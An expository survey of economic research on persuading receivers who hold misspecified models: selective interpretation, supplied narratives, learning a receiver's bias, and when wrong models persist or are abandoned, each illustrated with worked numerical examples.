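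The advisor can also leave the whole message visible but explain only part of it. In *Strategic Interpretations*, Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen (2019) describe an employee who wants to work hard only if she is likely to be promoted. The general manager talks to her and shakes her hand, and a human resources manager then tells her what his words, or his handshake, have meant in the past. Suppose his words and handshake are both warm if he plans to promote her, and only one of them, chosen at random, is warm if he doesn't. The human resources manager explains one that is warm and says nothing about the other.

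If the general manager explains the words, for example, he can truthfully say that everyone who got a promotion heard warm words, and so did half of those who did not. This doubles the odds the employee assigns to her own promotion. If she initially put her chance at one third or more, she now thinks promotion at least as likely as not and works hard, whatever he has decided. With four signs instead of two, he could make two of them warm for employees he does not plan to promote. Any given pair would be warm for one in six of those employees, so explaining that pair would persuade anyone with a prior of at least one in seven.

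When the scheme always succeeds, the managers don't need to commit to their messages in advance, because they would gain nothing by changing the message afterwards. The employee can't learn anything from which sign the human resources manager explains, since each is equally likely whether or not she will get the promotion. To learn anything, she would have to know what the other sign means.

Some receivers misread messages. Sun (2024), in *Misinterpreted Persuasion*, finds that this does not hurt a receiver who allows for her own errors, and that the advisor is worse off instead. Suppose the judge misreads one report in ten. If she knows this, the prosecutor has to offer a more accurate investigation, and his conviction rate falls from 60% to 54%. She still reaches the right verdict 70% of the time. If she doesn't know, he can keep the original investigation and get 58% of defendants convicted,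 and she is right only 66% of the time, which is less often than if she acquitted everyone.

### A receiver who only counts

A receiver can also be wrong because she has too few past cases to learn from. In *Frequentist Persuasion* (Sood and Best, 2025), the receiver doesn't know the advisor's strategy. She learns about it by counting how often each message went with each state in a random sample of past cases, and doesn't try to work it out from his interests.

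Suppose the judge has a record of 100 cases and convicts on a report of guilt only if at least half of the reports of guilt in the record were correct. In the prosecutor's original investigation, exactly half of such reports are correct in the long run, but the share in the record falls below half about 47% of the time by chance. The judge then acquits everyone, so the prosecutor's conviction rate drops from 60% to about 32%.

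The prosecutor can do better by being more honest. If the investigation points to guilt for only two in seven innocent defendants instead of three, 60% of its reports of guilt are correct. The judge's record then supports him about 93% of the time, and he gets about 47% of defendants convicted. The judge reaches the right verdict in about 79% of cases, compared with 70% when she knew exactly how the investigation worked, because her uncertainty makes the prosecutor leave a margin for error.

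As the record grows, the advisor can reduce the margin. Sood and Best prove that the outcome approaches what it would be with a fully informed judge, and that in many problems a record of limited length is best for the receiver. A longer record would always help her if the advisor's strategy stayed the same, but he adapts to it. Very short records can do harm even when the advisor and receiver want the same thing. An honest advisor may stop reporting a rare state separately because the receiver has seen too few examples to know what the report means.

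### Benefiting from an evaluator's mistake

A person can benefit from a receiver's wrong model without sending any messages. Echenique and Li (2025), in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, study an evaluator who is certain of a wrong figure for someone's ability and tries to learn how productive his effort is. The average result is

ability + effect of effort

and the employee, who knows the truth, responds to how closely she assesses him. Closer assessment makes his results a better guide to his ability, so his pay depends more on them and he works harder.

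For example, suppose the employee's average result is his ability plus effort × productivity, and effort costs him the equivalent of half its square in pay. If each extra point in his results raises his pay by h, he chooses an effort of h × productivity. Suppose the manager sets h, and her best choice is a quarter of what she believes his productivity is. His true ability is 5 and his true productivity is 2. A manager who knew this would set h at 0.5, he would choose an effort of 1, and his average result would be 7.

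If she is certain that his ability is 4, she expects 6 and gets 7. She credits the difference to effort and concludes that his productivity is about 2.45. She then assesses him more closely, and he works harder. This settles when she believes his productivity is 2.38 and he exerts an effort of 1.19, which she believes is 1.42. If his pay reflects only his perceived ability, he works 19% harder and earns 4 instead of 5.

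If she is certain that his ability is 6, the error benefits him. She expects 8 and gets 7, so she lowers her estimate of his productivity to 1.41 and assesses him less closely. He then works less, his results fall, and her estimate falls to 1.08, then to 0.55, and finally to the lowest productivity she considers possible. If that is close to zero, she hardly assesses him, he hardly works, and he gets paid for an ability of almost 6. He does this without lying to her, only by responding to the incentives she gave him.

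Echenique and Li show that underrating someone leads to a single equilibrium, while overrating him can lead to several, some with large errors. If the manager overrated the employee by half a point instead of one, she would settle at a productivity of either about 1.7 or the lowest value, depending on where she started.

The main application is to stereotypes, such as the belief that girls do well at school through diligence instead of talent. If employers pay for effort as well as ability, the underrated employee's pay rises from 7 to about 7.4. The pay gap closes or reverses, although everyone still underrates him.

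### When the mistake costs the better-informed party

A wrong model can also hurt the party that understands the situation. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (Li and Oikonomou, 2024) studies an employer who designs a payment contract for a worker with a wrong model of how effort affects results. The employer sees the results but not the effort, and payments cannot be negative. Even a small error in the worker's model can greatly reduce the employer's profit.

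Suppose effort costs a worker $10 and produces an exceptional result 1% of the time, and that exceptional results never happen without effort. If the worker knows this, the employer can offer a bonus of $1,000 for an exceptional result, which costs $10 on average and just compensates for the effort. If the worker is instead certain that the chance is 0.1%, the bonus has to be $10,000, which costs $100 on average. The employer would do better to reward ordinary good results. If these happen 89% of the time with effort and 45% without, and the worker has this roughly right, a bonus of about $22 is enough. It costs about $20 on average, because the worker would often earn it even without effort. The worker's error of less than one percentage point therefore doubles the employer's average cost from $10 to $20.

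The opposite error would be very profitable for the employer. A worker who is certain that the chance is 10% makes the effort for a $100 bonus, which costs the employer $1 on average.

Predicting how such a worker will behave is harder. Li and Oikonomou prove that when she has two possible actions, the share of time she spends on each converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium, under mild conditions on her beliefs. With three or more actions, the shares may never settle, and even finding an approximate equilibrium can take an impractical amount of computation. So an employer who knows the worker's wrong model exactly may still be unable to predict what she will do.

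### Finding the mistake by trial and error

An advisor may not know how the receiver is wrong, but he can experiment. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026), the receiver gives too little weight to what the advisor tells her:

belief she acts on = (1 − α) × prior + α × correct posterior

The advisor doesn't know α, which is at most 1. If α is 0.8, the judge with a prior of 30% and a threshold of 50% convicts only when the correct posterior is at least 55%. The prosecutor does best by aiming for exactly 55%, which gets 0.30/0.55, or about 54.5%, of defendants convicted.

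If the advisor aims for 60% instead, he still gets a 50% conviction rate, but if he aims for 54%, the judge never convicts. He should approach the limit from above, because aiming slightly too high loses him only a few convictions, while aiming even slightly too low loses him all of them.

Pan and colleagues' method searches for α in steps that shrink very quickly. The prosecutor begins with the smallest α at which persuasion is possible, here 0.286, and moves up in steps of 1/2. The first step, to 0.786, works, but the next would exceed 1. He squares the step to get 1/4, which is still too large, and squares it again to get 1/16. At 0.848 the judge refuses to convict, so he returns to 0.786 and continues in steps of 1/256. The judge refuses again at the fourth step, so the prosecutor knows after only two refusals that α lies between 0.797 and 0.801.

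His regret is the total he loses compared with an advisor who knew α from the start. Over T rounds, it grows no faster than log log T, and Pan and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that rate. With binary search, which tests the middle of the remaining range each time, regret grows like log T. For a million rounds, log T is about 20 and log log T is about 4, in base 2.

In the example, this receiver's bias protects her. She discounts what the prosecutor tells her, so he has to give her better evidence, and she reaches the right verdict about 75% of the time instead of 70%. Learning her bias only lets him avoid giving her even better evidence.

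She might also try to mislead him by refusing to convict on evidence that persuades her. He may then conclude that she is harder to persuade than she is and offer better evidence in future. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) considers the problem of an advisor who doesn't know the receiver's prior, which may come from earlier learning with a wrong model. In its example, a company charges for access to a language model by the amount of text processed, so it wants users to continue even when the model is unlikely to solve their problem.

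The advisor records how the receiver responds but waits before using what he has learned. This method relies on her caring much less about the future than about the present. She then gains little by pretending, so her responses are close to honest whenever a false one would greatly reduce her payoff. Over T rounds, his regret grows no faster than the square of log T.

### What the advisor needs to know

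A real advisor may not have the knowledge or control that these schemes require. The consultant has to know that the owner treats all contracts alike and roughly where her threshold is. If her threshold were 91% instead of 80%, the same advice would make her ignore him completely. He must also recognize a large contract before he advises on it. In the 20-round game, the advisor knows which round will matter most and that the game will last until then. Without that knowledge, he could make sacrifices to build a reputation and never use it.

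The manager who redacts his messages needs an analyst who knows what full messages mean but never compares redacted ones with how the companies turned out. If she did, she would find that only 30% of the companies she approved were good. The prosecutor with the biased judge has to know her prior and her threshold, commit to each investigation in advance, and see every verdict. He also needs her bias to be described by a single number that stays fixed. If it changed over time, he could end up just beyond her limit, where she never convicts.

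## Can an advisor supply the wrong model?

An advisor can also propose a wrong model himself, whereas so far he has needed a receiver who already misunderstood something. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study an advisor who gives the receiver no new facts, only a way to interpret the facts she has. She adopts his interpretation if it explains those facts at least as well as her own.

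In the main example, an investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur's sixth startup. The first two failed and the next three succeeded. The investor correctly believes that all the startups have the same success rate θ, and at the start she considered every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives the sixth startup a 57% chance of success. An advisor who wants her to invest says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. If she accepts this, the chance rises to 80%.

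She compares the two accounts by how probable each makes the record:

fit of model m = Σ p(ω) · πm(h|ω), summed over the states ω

Here h is the record, p(ω) is her prior belief in state ω, and πm(h|ω) is the probability of the record in that state according to m. The states in this example are the possible success rates, so the sum becomes an integral:

- one rate throughout: ∫θ³(1 − θ)² dθ = 1/60, or 1.7%
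- a new rate after the second startup: ∫(1 − θ)² dθ × ∫θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%

The false account fits five times as well, so she adopts it.

This investor doesn't think up explanations of her own, discount the advisor's because of his interests, or consider that he chose it after seeing the record. He could have placed the change after any of the first four startups. If she had considered those four possibilities equally likely in advance, the record would favor a change over no change by only 2.3 to 1. Averaging the two explanations in proportion to their fit, instead of picking one, would help her much less, because she would still put the chance of success at 76%.

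### The tradeoff between fit and movement

An advisor can't make an investor believe just anything. Suppose she thinks that 20% of funds are good, and she will buy a fund if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. She believes that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones had high returns last year. The fund her advisor recommends had high returns, which she would expect of 35% of funds, so she now thinks it is 43% likely to be good.

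If the broker tells her that only good funds have high returns, his story has a fit of just 20%, and she rejects it because her own model has a fit of 35%. If he instead says that all good funds and 18.75% of bad ones have high returns, his story fits as well as her model. It raises her belief that the fund is good to 57%, and she buys.

No story could have raised it further. Under model m, her belief in state ω after seeing h is p(ω) · πm(h|ω) divided by the fit of m. The likelihood πm(h|ω) is at most one, and she accepts m only if it fits at least as well as her current model. Therefore

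belief in ω after h ≤ p(ω) / (fit of her current model)

For the fund, the limit is 0.20/0.35, or 57%. If she thought only 10% of funds were good, the limit would be 33%, and no interpretation of last year's returns could persuade her to buy.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam express the tradeoff as an equation. They define movement as the largest ratio, across states, of the new belief to the prior. Among models that lead to a given belief, the best possible fit is exactly 1/movement. If a model explains the data well, the data are unsurprising under that model and give little reason to change one's mind.

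### Why hearing the truth may not help

The investor with the five startups already had the correct model but gave it up. The correct model has to allow for every record chance could have produced, so it assigns a low probability to the one that occurred. The advisor can wait for the record and then design a story to fit it. If she were willing to consider any interpretation, not only a change in the success rate, he could raise her estimate to 99%.

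The prosecutor can use even meaningless evidence. Suppose the judge starts with a 30% belief in guilt and convicts at 50%, and half of all defendants have shaking hands, whether or not they are guilty. When a defendant's hands shake, the prosecutor says that this happens to every guilty defendant and to two in seven innocent ones. When they don't, he says the same about steady hands. Either story has a fit of 50%, as the truth does, and raises the judge's belief to 60%. She therefore convicts everyone, whereas the prosecutor who could only choose an investigation got at most 60% of defendants convicted.

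More data can make a receiver easier to mislead. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that an advisor can't mislead a receiver who has enough evidence with an undisputed meaning. But when enough of the evidence is open to interpretation, he can induce any belief that the undisputed facts don't rule out, because a long and varied record is very improbable under the receiver's own model. They suggest this is why chart-based stock tips are popular. In one example, an analyst chose a floor and a ceiling for Amazon's share price after seeing its recent path, and his account fitted that path four times as well as the theory that prices move at random.

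A second advisor with the opposite interest may not bring out the truth either. Suppose a juror is open to any reading of the evidence, and the prosecution and the defense each offer one. The side that benefits from her prior can say that the evidence was bound to turn out as it did. No story can fit the evidence better, and this one leaves her belief unchanged. In equilibrium, she reaches the verdict she would have reached without the evidence. An advisor who wants her to reach the right conclusion may therefore do better with an untrue story that fits the evidence more closely than the truth does.

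Experiments partly support the assumption that people choose the model that fits best. According to *Causal Persuasion* (2026), Aina and Schneider found that people do not weigh competing models as Bayes' rule requires, and that many rely only on the one that fits best. In Ambuehl and Thysen's experiment, some people who couldn't tell which model was correct considered the worst case instead. An investor who did that would judge the sixth startup by the 57% and ignore the 80%.

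### Stories told before the facts arrive

The prosecutor's two stories contradict each other, and a judge who heard both might object. But *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) shows that an advisor can succeed even if he offers the receiver all his stories in advance, without knowing what the receiver will see.

Her example is a politician who wants a voter to believe he is the rightful winner of an election whatever the reported result. Suppose the voter starts out 60% sure that the politician has the most support. Before the vote, the voter hears both that the count is fair and gets the winner right 90% of the time, and that it is rigged and gets the winner wrong 90% of the time. If the count is fair, the politician should be declared the winner with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, and if it is rigged, with probability 42%. So if he is declared the winner, the voter concludes that the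 count was fair. If he is declared the loser, the voter concludes that it was rigged, because that result had a 58% chance under a rigged count and 42% under a fair one. Either way, the voter ends up 93% sure that he really won.

This voter's belief can rise above 60% after either result, because each result leads her to adopt a different model. A rational voter's later beliefs must average 60%, so they can't both be higher. The same pair of stories would backfire with a voter who started at 40%. She would think the count was rigged if he won and fair if he lost, and her confidence in him would fall to 7% either way. Aina argues that exposure to conflicting stories can polarize people in this way.

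There is still a limit to how far the advisor can raise a belief. Each model's probabilities for the two results add up to one, so the fits of the stories that win after each result must add up to at least one. A story that raises a belief from p to ν has a fit of at most p/ν. To reach the same ν after both results, the advisor therefore needs 2p/ν ≥ 1, so ν can be at most 2p. A voter who starts at 30% can reach 60%, and one who starts at 50% can reach 100%. With more possible results, the advisor could raise beliefs further. Aina shows that if the receiver already has a model of her own, the advisor can produce the same beliefs by speaking before the result as by speaking after it.

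A receiver could defend herself by insisting on a single story that covers every case and matches how often each kind of evidence appears. Her beliefs would then have to average to her prior again. But this requirement can hurt her. Suppose three companies in ten are good, and an analyst approves those she thinks are at least 50% likely to be good. All three good companies and one bad one have strong records, and the other six bad ones have ordinary records. If she understood this, she would approve the four with strong records and be right about nine companies in ten.

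An advisor who wants approvals doesn't need to reinterpret strong records. When he sees an ordinary one, he says that every good company has an ordinary record, as do three in seven bad companies. His story implies that 60% of records are ordinary, which matches the known frequency. It also implies that the company has exactly a 50% chance of being good, which is enough for her to approve it. She ends up approving all ten companies, though only three are good.

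Suppose she demands one story for both kinds of record. He can no longer get approval for both, so he keeps his story about ordinary records, which are more common. In that story, a strong record is a sure sign of a bad company. She approves the six bad companies with ordinary records and rejects all three good ones, so she is right about only one of the ten companies. The requirement cuts his approvals from ten to six but makes her decisions worse.

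### What happens when new data arrive

The analyst would discover the mistake if she later learned which companies were good. The investor does see how the startups turn out, but failures lower her estimate of the next startup's chances before they give her reason to reject the advisor's story. Suppose she accepts his story that the entrepreneur changed after the second startup, and the next four startups all fail. The story still fits the whole record as well as the truth does, and would fit worse only after a fifth failure. But under that story, her estimate of the next startup's chances has already fallen from 80% to 44%, so the story is no longer much use to the advisor.

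He can then offer another story. If the tenth startup succeeds, he can say that the entrepreneur has changed again and only this last result counts:

| Account | Fit | Chance that the next startup succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One rate throughout (true) | 1 in 2,310 | 42% |
| Change after the second startup | 1 in 1,890 | 50% |
| Change after the ninth startup | 1 in 1,680 | 67% |

The new story beats both the truth and his earlier story, after a single success.

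Jim Collins's 2001 business book *Good to Great* is a similar case. Collins picked 11 companies because their shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years, then looked for what they had in common. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that the explanation that these companies had made a leap fitted their share returns eight times as well as the explanation that nothing had changed and they were lucky. Over nearly 20 further years, the companies did slightly worse than the market, and with those years included, the leap explanation fits 25% worse than luck. The book was still among the five best-selling business books in 2016–2017. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that Collins had by then moved to a new explanation, in which the companies became great and later fell.

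A receiver might hold the advisor to what he said before. To see how much this helps, they consider an entrepreneur with two past startups. The advisor interprets the first result when it arrives and the full record after the second. The investor, who is open to any interpretation, then makes a single decision about a third startup. Her final estimate of its chances depends on what she does with his first story:

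| Use of the first story | Two failures | One of each | Two successes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She ignores it | 83% | 92% | 83% | 86% |
| His second story must be consistent with it | 83% | 92% | 83% | 86% |
| The belief it created becomes her new prior | 88% | 63% | 88% | 79% |
| His second story must fit better than it does | 100% | 75% | 100% | 92% |
| Correct estimate | 25% | 50% | 75% | 50% |

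The receiver gains nothing by demanding consistency, because the advisor can begin by saying that the first result was inevitable and that it is too early to learn anything. If she demands that a new story fit better than his first, she becomes easier to mislead. After a first failure, he proposes a story in which a second failure is impossible. If a second failure happens anyway, that story has a fit of zero, and she will accept any replacement.

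The investor would be better protected if the advisor could no longer revise his story, because new results would test a story he designed without seeing them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam expect this to weaken his influence but not remove it. Their investor also decides only once, so she never loses money on one bad story before hearing the next.

An advisor who supplies the evidence as well as the model might not need to keep changing his story. *Persuasion in the Long Run* (Ko, 2025) briefly describes a working paper on this problem, *Strategically controlling world-views* (Ba, Dmitriev, Hang and Papazyan, 2025). The receiver doesn't know whether the advisor is biased. She compares a false model, in which he discloses everything, with the true one, in which he discloses selectively. She switches between them according to how well each explains what she has seen, and the biased advisor wants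 her to settle on the false one. If the true model predicts his reports exactly, she can keep using the false one indefinitely only if it predicts them equally well. He would then have to limit his selective reporting to what full disclosure could also have produced.

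## When does a receiver give up a wrong model?

Exploitation may not be permanent, because people drop theories that keep failing. A receiver with only one model can't abandon it by applying Bayes' rule, but if she has a second one in mind, she can compare the two. For example, the owner believes that her consultant is equally reliable on all contracts, but he is always right about routine contracts and always wrong about large ones. She would discover this quickly if her second model were correct and she recorded the relevant facts.

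### Fifteen contracts

Statisticians compare two models by the Bayes factor, which is the likelihood of the data under one model divided by their likelihood under the other. Suppose the owner's rival model is the exact truth, which gives a probability of 1 to everything she sees. Her own model, with its constant reliability of 90%, gives a probability of 0.9 to right advice on a routine contract and 0.1 to wrong advice on a large one. Each routine contract therefore multiplies the Bayes factor in favor of the rival by 1/0.9, or 1.11, and each large one multiplies it by 1/0.1, or 10. The average growth of the log Bayes factor per contract she checks equals the misfit of her model:

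0.9 × ln(1/0.9) + 0.1 × ln(1/0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325

The Bayes factor typically passes 100 to 1 after about 15 contracts, because the natural log of 100 is about 4.6 and 4.6/0.325 is 14.2. Most of the evidence comes from the large contracts.

In practice she wouldn't know the true figures in advance. A more realistic rival says only that the consultant has one reliability for routine contracts and another for large ones, and that each could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. The fit of this model is an average over all those values, and most of them predict badly. After 30 contracts, 3 of them large, the Bayes factor is

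(1/28 × 1/4) / (0.9²⁷ × 0.1³) ≈ 154

With the true figures it would have been about 17,000. She now needs about 29 contracts to pass 100, instead of 15. The penalty for not knowing the figures grows much more slowly than the evidence, so the penalty delays her discovery but doesn't prevent it.

She may also check too rarely. If she learns how the advice turned out for only one contract in ten, 15 checks take 150 contracts, and by then she has lost $40,000 on each of about 15 large ones. If she checks only routine contracts, she never sees evidence against her model. Her estimate of his reliability rises toward 100%, which fits the routine contracts as well as the correct model does, so she trusts him even more on the large ones.

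She may also never think of the correct alternative model. Perhaps she wrongly suspects that the consultant favors suppliers from his home town. She splits her records by town and finds that he is right about 90% of the time in both groups. The model with favoritism fits no better than her own and is penalized for its extra figure, so the test strengthens her belief that his reliability is constant.

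### Which wrong models survive a challenge

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies a person who uses one model at a time and keeps a rival in reserve. She switches to the rival when the Bayes factor in its favor exceeds a threshold α > 1, and switches back if that factor falls below 1/α. She updates her beliefs within each model by Bayes' rule and takes the action that looks best under the model she is using. The statisticians Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery recommend a threshold of 20 for strong evidence, and the owner's Bayes factor would reach 20 after about ten contracts.

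In Ba's terms, a model persists if the receiver has some chance of eventually settling on it for good. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the model's predictions match everything she sees. Ba proves that a model can persist against every rival, including the truth, only if it has such an equilibrium and she has some chance of settling into it. Conversely, any model that meets this condition can persist against every rival if she starts with a suitable prior.

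Raising the threshold only delays the rejection of a model that fails this test, because the evidence against it keeps growing. Even with a threshold of a million, the owner would give up her model after about 43 contracts. The rival model doesn't have to be close to the truth. Suppose it predicts that the consultant is right about 91% of routine contracts and 81% of large ones, which is a tenth of the way from her model's predictions to the truth. The Bayes factor in its favor would pass 20 after about 40 contracts. But she would keep following his advice on large contracts, because 81% is above the 80% she requires.

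In one of Ba's examples, an artist's average sales are (effort + talent) × demand. Her effort can be 0, 1 or 2, which costs her 0, 1.5 or 5. Her true talent is 1 and demand is 2, so her best effort is 1. If she is sure that her talent is 2, she underrates demand and works too little, as the overconfident worker did. She ends up making no effort and believing that demand is 1, so she expects average sales of (0 + 2) × 1 = 2. Her true average is also (0 + 1) × 2 = 2, so a rival model with the correct talent can't predict her sales any better.

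If she is sure that her talent is 0, she never reaches such a state. At an effort of 1 she infers a demand of 4 and works harder, and at an effort of 2 she infers a demand of 3 and works less. In the long run she believes that demand is about 3.5 and spends four fifths of her time at the lower effort. She expects average sales of 3.5 at an effort of 1 and 7 at an effort of 2, but the true averages are 4 and 6. If sales have a standard deviation of 1, the log Bayes factor in favor of the correct model grows by 0.2 per period, so the Bayes factor passes 20 to 1 after about 15 periods.

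Ba concludes that overconfidence is more likely to last than underconfidence. The contrast arises partly because the artist can choose from only a limited set of efforts. The manager who underrated herself could adjust her team's freedom as finely as she liked, and she settled where her forecasts came true. *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”* (Ba, 2025) shows that for any discrete set of efforts, some range of underconfidence fails the test.

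Even an overconfident artist may switch models before her beliefs settle. Ba proves that, under some technical conditions, a model survives every rival only if the artist initially gives a probability of at least 1/α to the hypotheses that support its self-confirming equilibria. If the switching threshold α is 20, that probability is 5%. A correct model can fail this requirement. Suppose someone believes that her success rate is either 50%, which is true, or 30%, and gives the true figure a prior of 4%. She would eventually become certain of 50%, but a rival model that predicted 50% from the start would fit 25 times better. Because that exceeds the threshold of 20, she would switch to the rival.

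That switch does no harm, but in another of Ba's examples a television viewer gives up a correct model for a wrong one. The viewer wants to know whether the facts favor the left, the right or neither side. The truth is neither, and half of all events favor the left. A left-leaning outlet reports these accurately and turns 40% of the others into stories that favor the left, so 70% of its stories do. The viewer's correct model allows for this slant. If the facts favored the left, 70% of events would too, and she would expect 82% of the outlet's stories to favor the left. A cruder model ignores the slant and assumes the facts favor either the left or the right, so it predicts that 70% of stories will favor the left if the facts do.

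Suppose she is initially nearly certain that the facts favor the left, and gives "neither" a prior of 1 in 1,000. She watches the left-leaning outlet and sees 70% instead of 82%. If the cruder model began with even odds between its two states, the Bayes factor in its favor is about 250 by the time she considers "neither" as likely as "left". With a threshold of 20, she has already switched to the cruder model by then, and the outlet's reports match exactly what she now expects. Ba proves that the chance of a permanent switch approaches 100% as her initial certainty approaches 100%.

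A receiver is more likely to keep a wrong model if she compares it only with others of the same kind. The taxpayer who considers only flat rates never finds one that fits better than 25%, and the owner who considers only constant reliabilities never finds one that fits better than 90%. Ba shows that models can survive such limited comparisons even though they fit the data badly.

Too many rivals can also be a problem, because one may fit the record by luck. In an earlier version of the paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba (2021) finds that even the true model may not persist if the number of rivals is unlimited. With a limited number, the main results still hold if the threshold is high enough.

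### Trust that never comes back

A receiver who is ready to change models may also lose trust in an advisor who is telling the truth. In Ko's model, a seller offers a product to a new buyer each period, and 30% of the products are good. A buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one, so she buys if she thinks the product is at least 50% likely to be good. The seller's test works like the prosecutor's investigation. Every good product passes, and so do three in seven bad ones. He therefore sells 60% of the time, and half of what he sells is good. If only good products passed, he would sell 30% of the time.

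Buyers can see what happened to earlier buyers. They start by believing the seller's description of the test, which is true. Their rival model is that the test is worthless and passes 60% of products whatever their quality. Each period changes the Bayes factor in favor of this suspicion:

| What buyers see | Probability if the description is true | Probability if the test is worthless | Effect on suspicion |
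|---|---|---|---|
| A good purchase | 30% | 18% | × 0.6 |
| A bad purchase | 30% | 42% | × 1.4 |
| A failed test and no purchase | 40% | 40% | none |

If buyers kept buying, their suspicion would fade, because a good purchase lowers it by more than a bad one raises it. But if their suspicion crosses their threshold first, they stop buying, because a product is only 30% likely to be good if the test is worthless. From then on they see only how many products pass the test. Both models predict that 60% will pass, so this evidence never changes the Bayes factor, and the buyers' trust can't recover.

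Ko calls an action revealing if its payoff shows the receiver what the state was. Here only buying is revealing, because buyers don't learn the quality of products they turn down. If they did, both actions would be revealing, and Ko proves that buyers would come to trust the seller in the long run.

With a threshold of 1.39, one bad purchase at the start is enough to end trust. In Ko's simulations, trust survived only about 32% of the time, which leaves the seller with average sales of about 19%. A patient seller does better with the test that only good products pass, because it never leads to a bad purchase. He prefers that test up to a threshold somewhere between 1.6 and 1.7. With a threshold of 20, buyers would give up on him only after at least nine bad purchases. The Bayes factor against a true description doesn't rise on average (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 1), so the chance that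 it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The seller therefore keeps the less accurate test at this threshold.

The seller can also choose something in between, sometimes certifying a good product beyond doubt. A certified purchase multiplies the buyer's suspicion by 0.3, which more than offsets three bad purchases. In the simulations, a patient seller should reveal more when buyers lose trust more easily.

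In Ko's model, the announced rule is true, so the lasting error is distrust. The seller loses his sales, but the buyers are no worse off, since the products that passed his test were as likely to be bad as good. Buyers benefit from their suspicion only if it leads him to adopt the accurate test. If the seller were lying and his test were worthless, 70% of purchases would be bad. The log Bayes factor would then grow by about 0.08 per purchase, and buyers with a threshold of 20 would typically detect the lie after about 36 purchases.

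An advisor who wants the receiver to take a non-revealing action is much safer. In Ko's other example, a traffic authority wants drivers to slow down. It enforces the speed limit 30% of the time. It puts up a warning sign whenever it enforces the limit, and three times in seven when it doesn't. A driver who sees the sign slows down and never learns whether the police were there. A driver who sees no sign speeds and never gets a fine, as the authority announced. The probability of a trip with no sign and no fine is 40% under the announced rule and 28% if the signs mean nothing, so each such trip multiplies suspicion by 0.7. No event can raise suspicion, and drivers slow down 60% of the time for as long as the signs remain.

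Ko's authority tells the truth, but drivers could go on believing a false announcement for just as long. Suppose the authority enforced the limit only 15% of the time but still put up the sign 60% of the time, including whenever it enforced. Drivers would see what they expected. The chance of enforcement when the sign was up would be 25% instead of 50%, so they would gain by ignoring it. But they would never find this out as long as they obeyed the sign. For a similar reason, Ba finds that extreme pessimism about the stock market, which keeps investors out of it, is more likely to last than extreme optimism.

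### Evidence that nobody records

The owner could catch her consultant within 15 contracts only if she recorded each contract's size along with the result. Under her own model, she has no reason to do that. If she only counts right and wrong advice, both her model and the true one predict that 90% of the advice is right, so the Bayes factor stays at 1 however many contracts she checks.

*Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) proposes a theory in which people pay attention only to what is useful according to their model, and abandon the model if what they notice is far more likely under an alternative. For example, a patient often takes a cold medicine that does nothing. She is sure she rarely recovers quickly without it, so she tracks how fast she recovers only when she takes it.

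Suppose that 60% of her colds clear up within a week with or without the medicine, but she believes that only 20% would without it. She sees 60% clear up with it and concludes that it works very well. A dozen untreated colds would typically provide evidence of about 100 to 1 against her belief, but she doesn't keep track of them because she thinks she already knows the answer. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call such an error attentionally stable. If keeping track takes even slight effort, the error persists, because she sees no benefit in doing it. If she were unsure how fast she recovers without the medicine, she would keep track and discover the mistake. Similarly, the students who didn't know the base rate learned more from feedback than those who did.

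The theory predicts that categories that are too coarse last longer than categories that are too fine. An owner who wrongly thinks that a consultant's reliability depends on contract size keeps separate records for large and small contracts, and learns from them that it doesn't. If she instead wrongly thinks that size is irrelevant, she keeps a single record, from which she can't learn that it matters. Large errors can also be more stable than small ones, because someone who greatly underestimates how much something matters has less reason to measure it.

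People sometimes discover a mistake through something they track for another purpose. The owner expects to gain about $5,450 from every ten contracts but loses about $39,100. If she follows her profits, she will soon notice that something is wrong, even if she can't say what. The consultant would be safer if his bad advice made her miss good deals, because those losses would not appear in her accounts. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues make a similar point about a bagel seller, who is likely to notice if he misjudges demand at his current price, because his profits will surprise him, but may never notice that he misjudges demand at another price, even if that mistake costs him more. Delegating the tracking to other people or to algorithms can make accidental discoveries rarer, because a person then sees only the answers to the questions she thought to ask.

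Most of the evidence for this theory is indirect. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite the seaweed farmers who ignored pod size, and investors with large portfolios who would have done better by choosing at random which assets to sell. These cases fit the theory, but they don't show that a wrong model directed anyone's attention. The theory also assumes that people ignore everything that is irrelevant under their model, which Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues acknowledge is an exaggeration.

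### Better models that lead to worse decisions

Even if a few people find a model that fits the data better, others may not adopt it. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) describe a population where each generation learns from data the previous one produced. Models that lead to higher payoffs become more common, because people either imitate success or inherit their parents' way of thinking, so a better fit helps a model spread only if it leads people to better actions.

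One of their examples is a population that mistakes a progressive tax for a flat one. People choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5, and their income is their effort plus some luck. After tax and the cost of effort, the average payoffs are about 2.50, 2.80 and 2.60. Those who believe in a flat tax choose 5, which is too much. A few people then start to allow for a rate that rises smoothly with income. At an effort of 5, their incomes are close to the point where a much higher rate begins, so their tax bills rise steeply with income. They assume the rate climbs this way at all incomes and cut their effort to 3. They now understand their bills better than everyone else but earn 2.50 instead of 2.60, so their model dies out.

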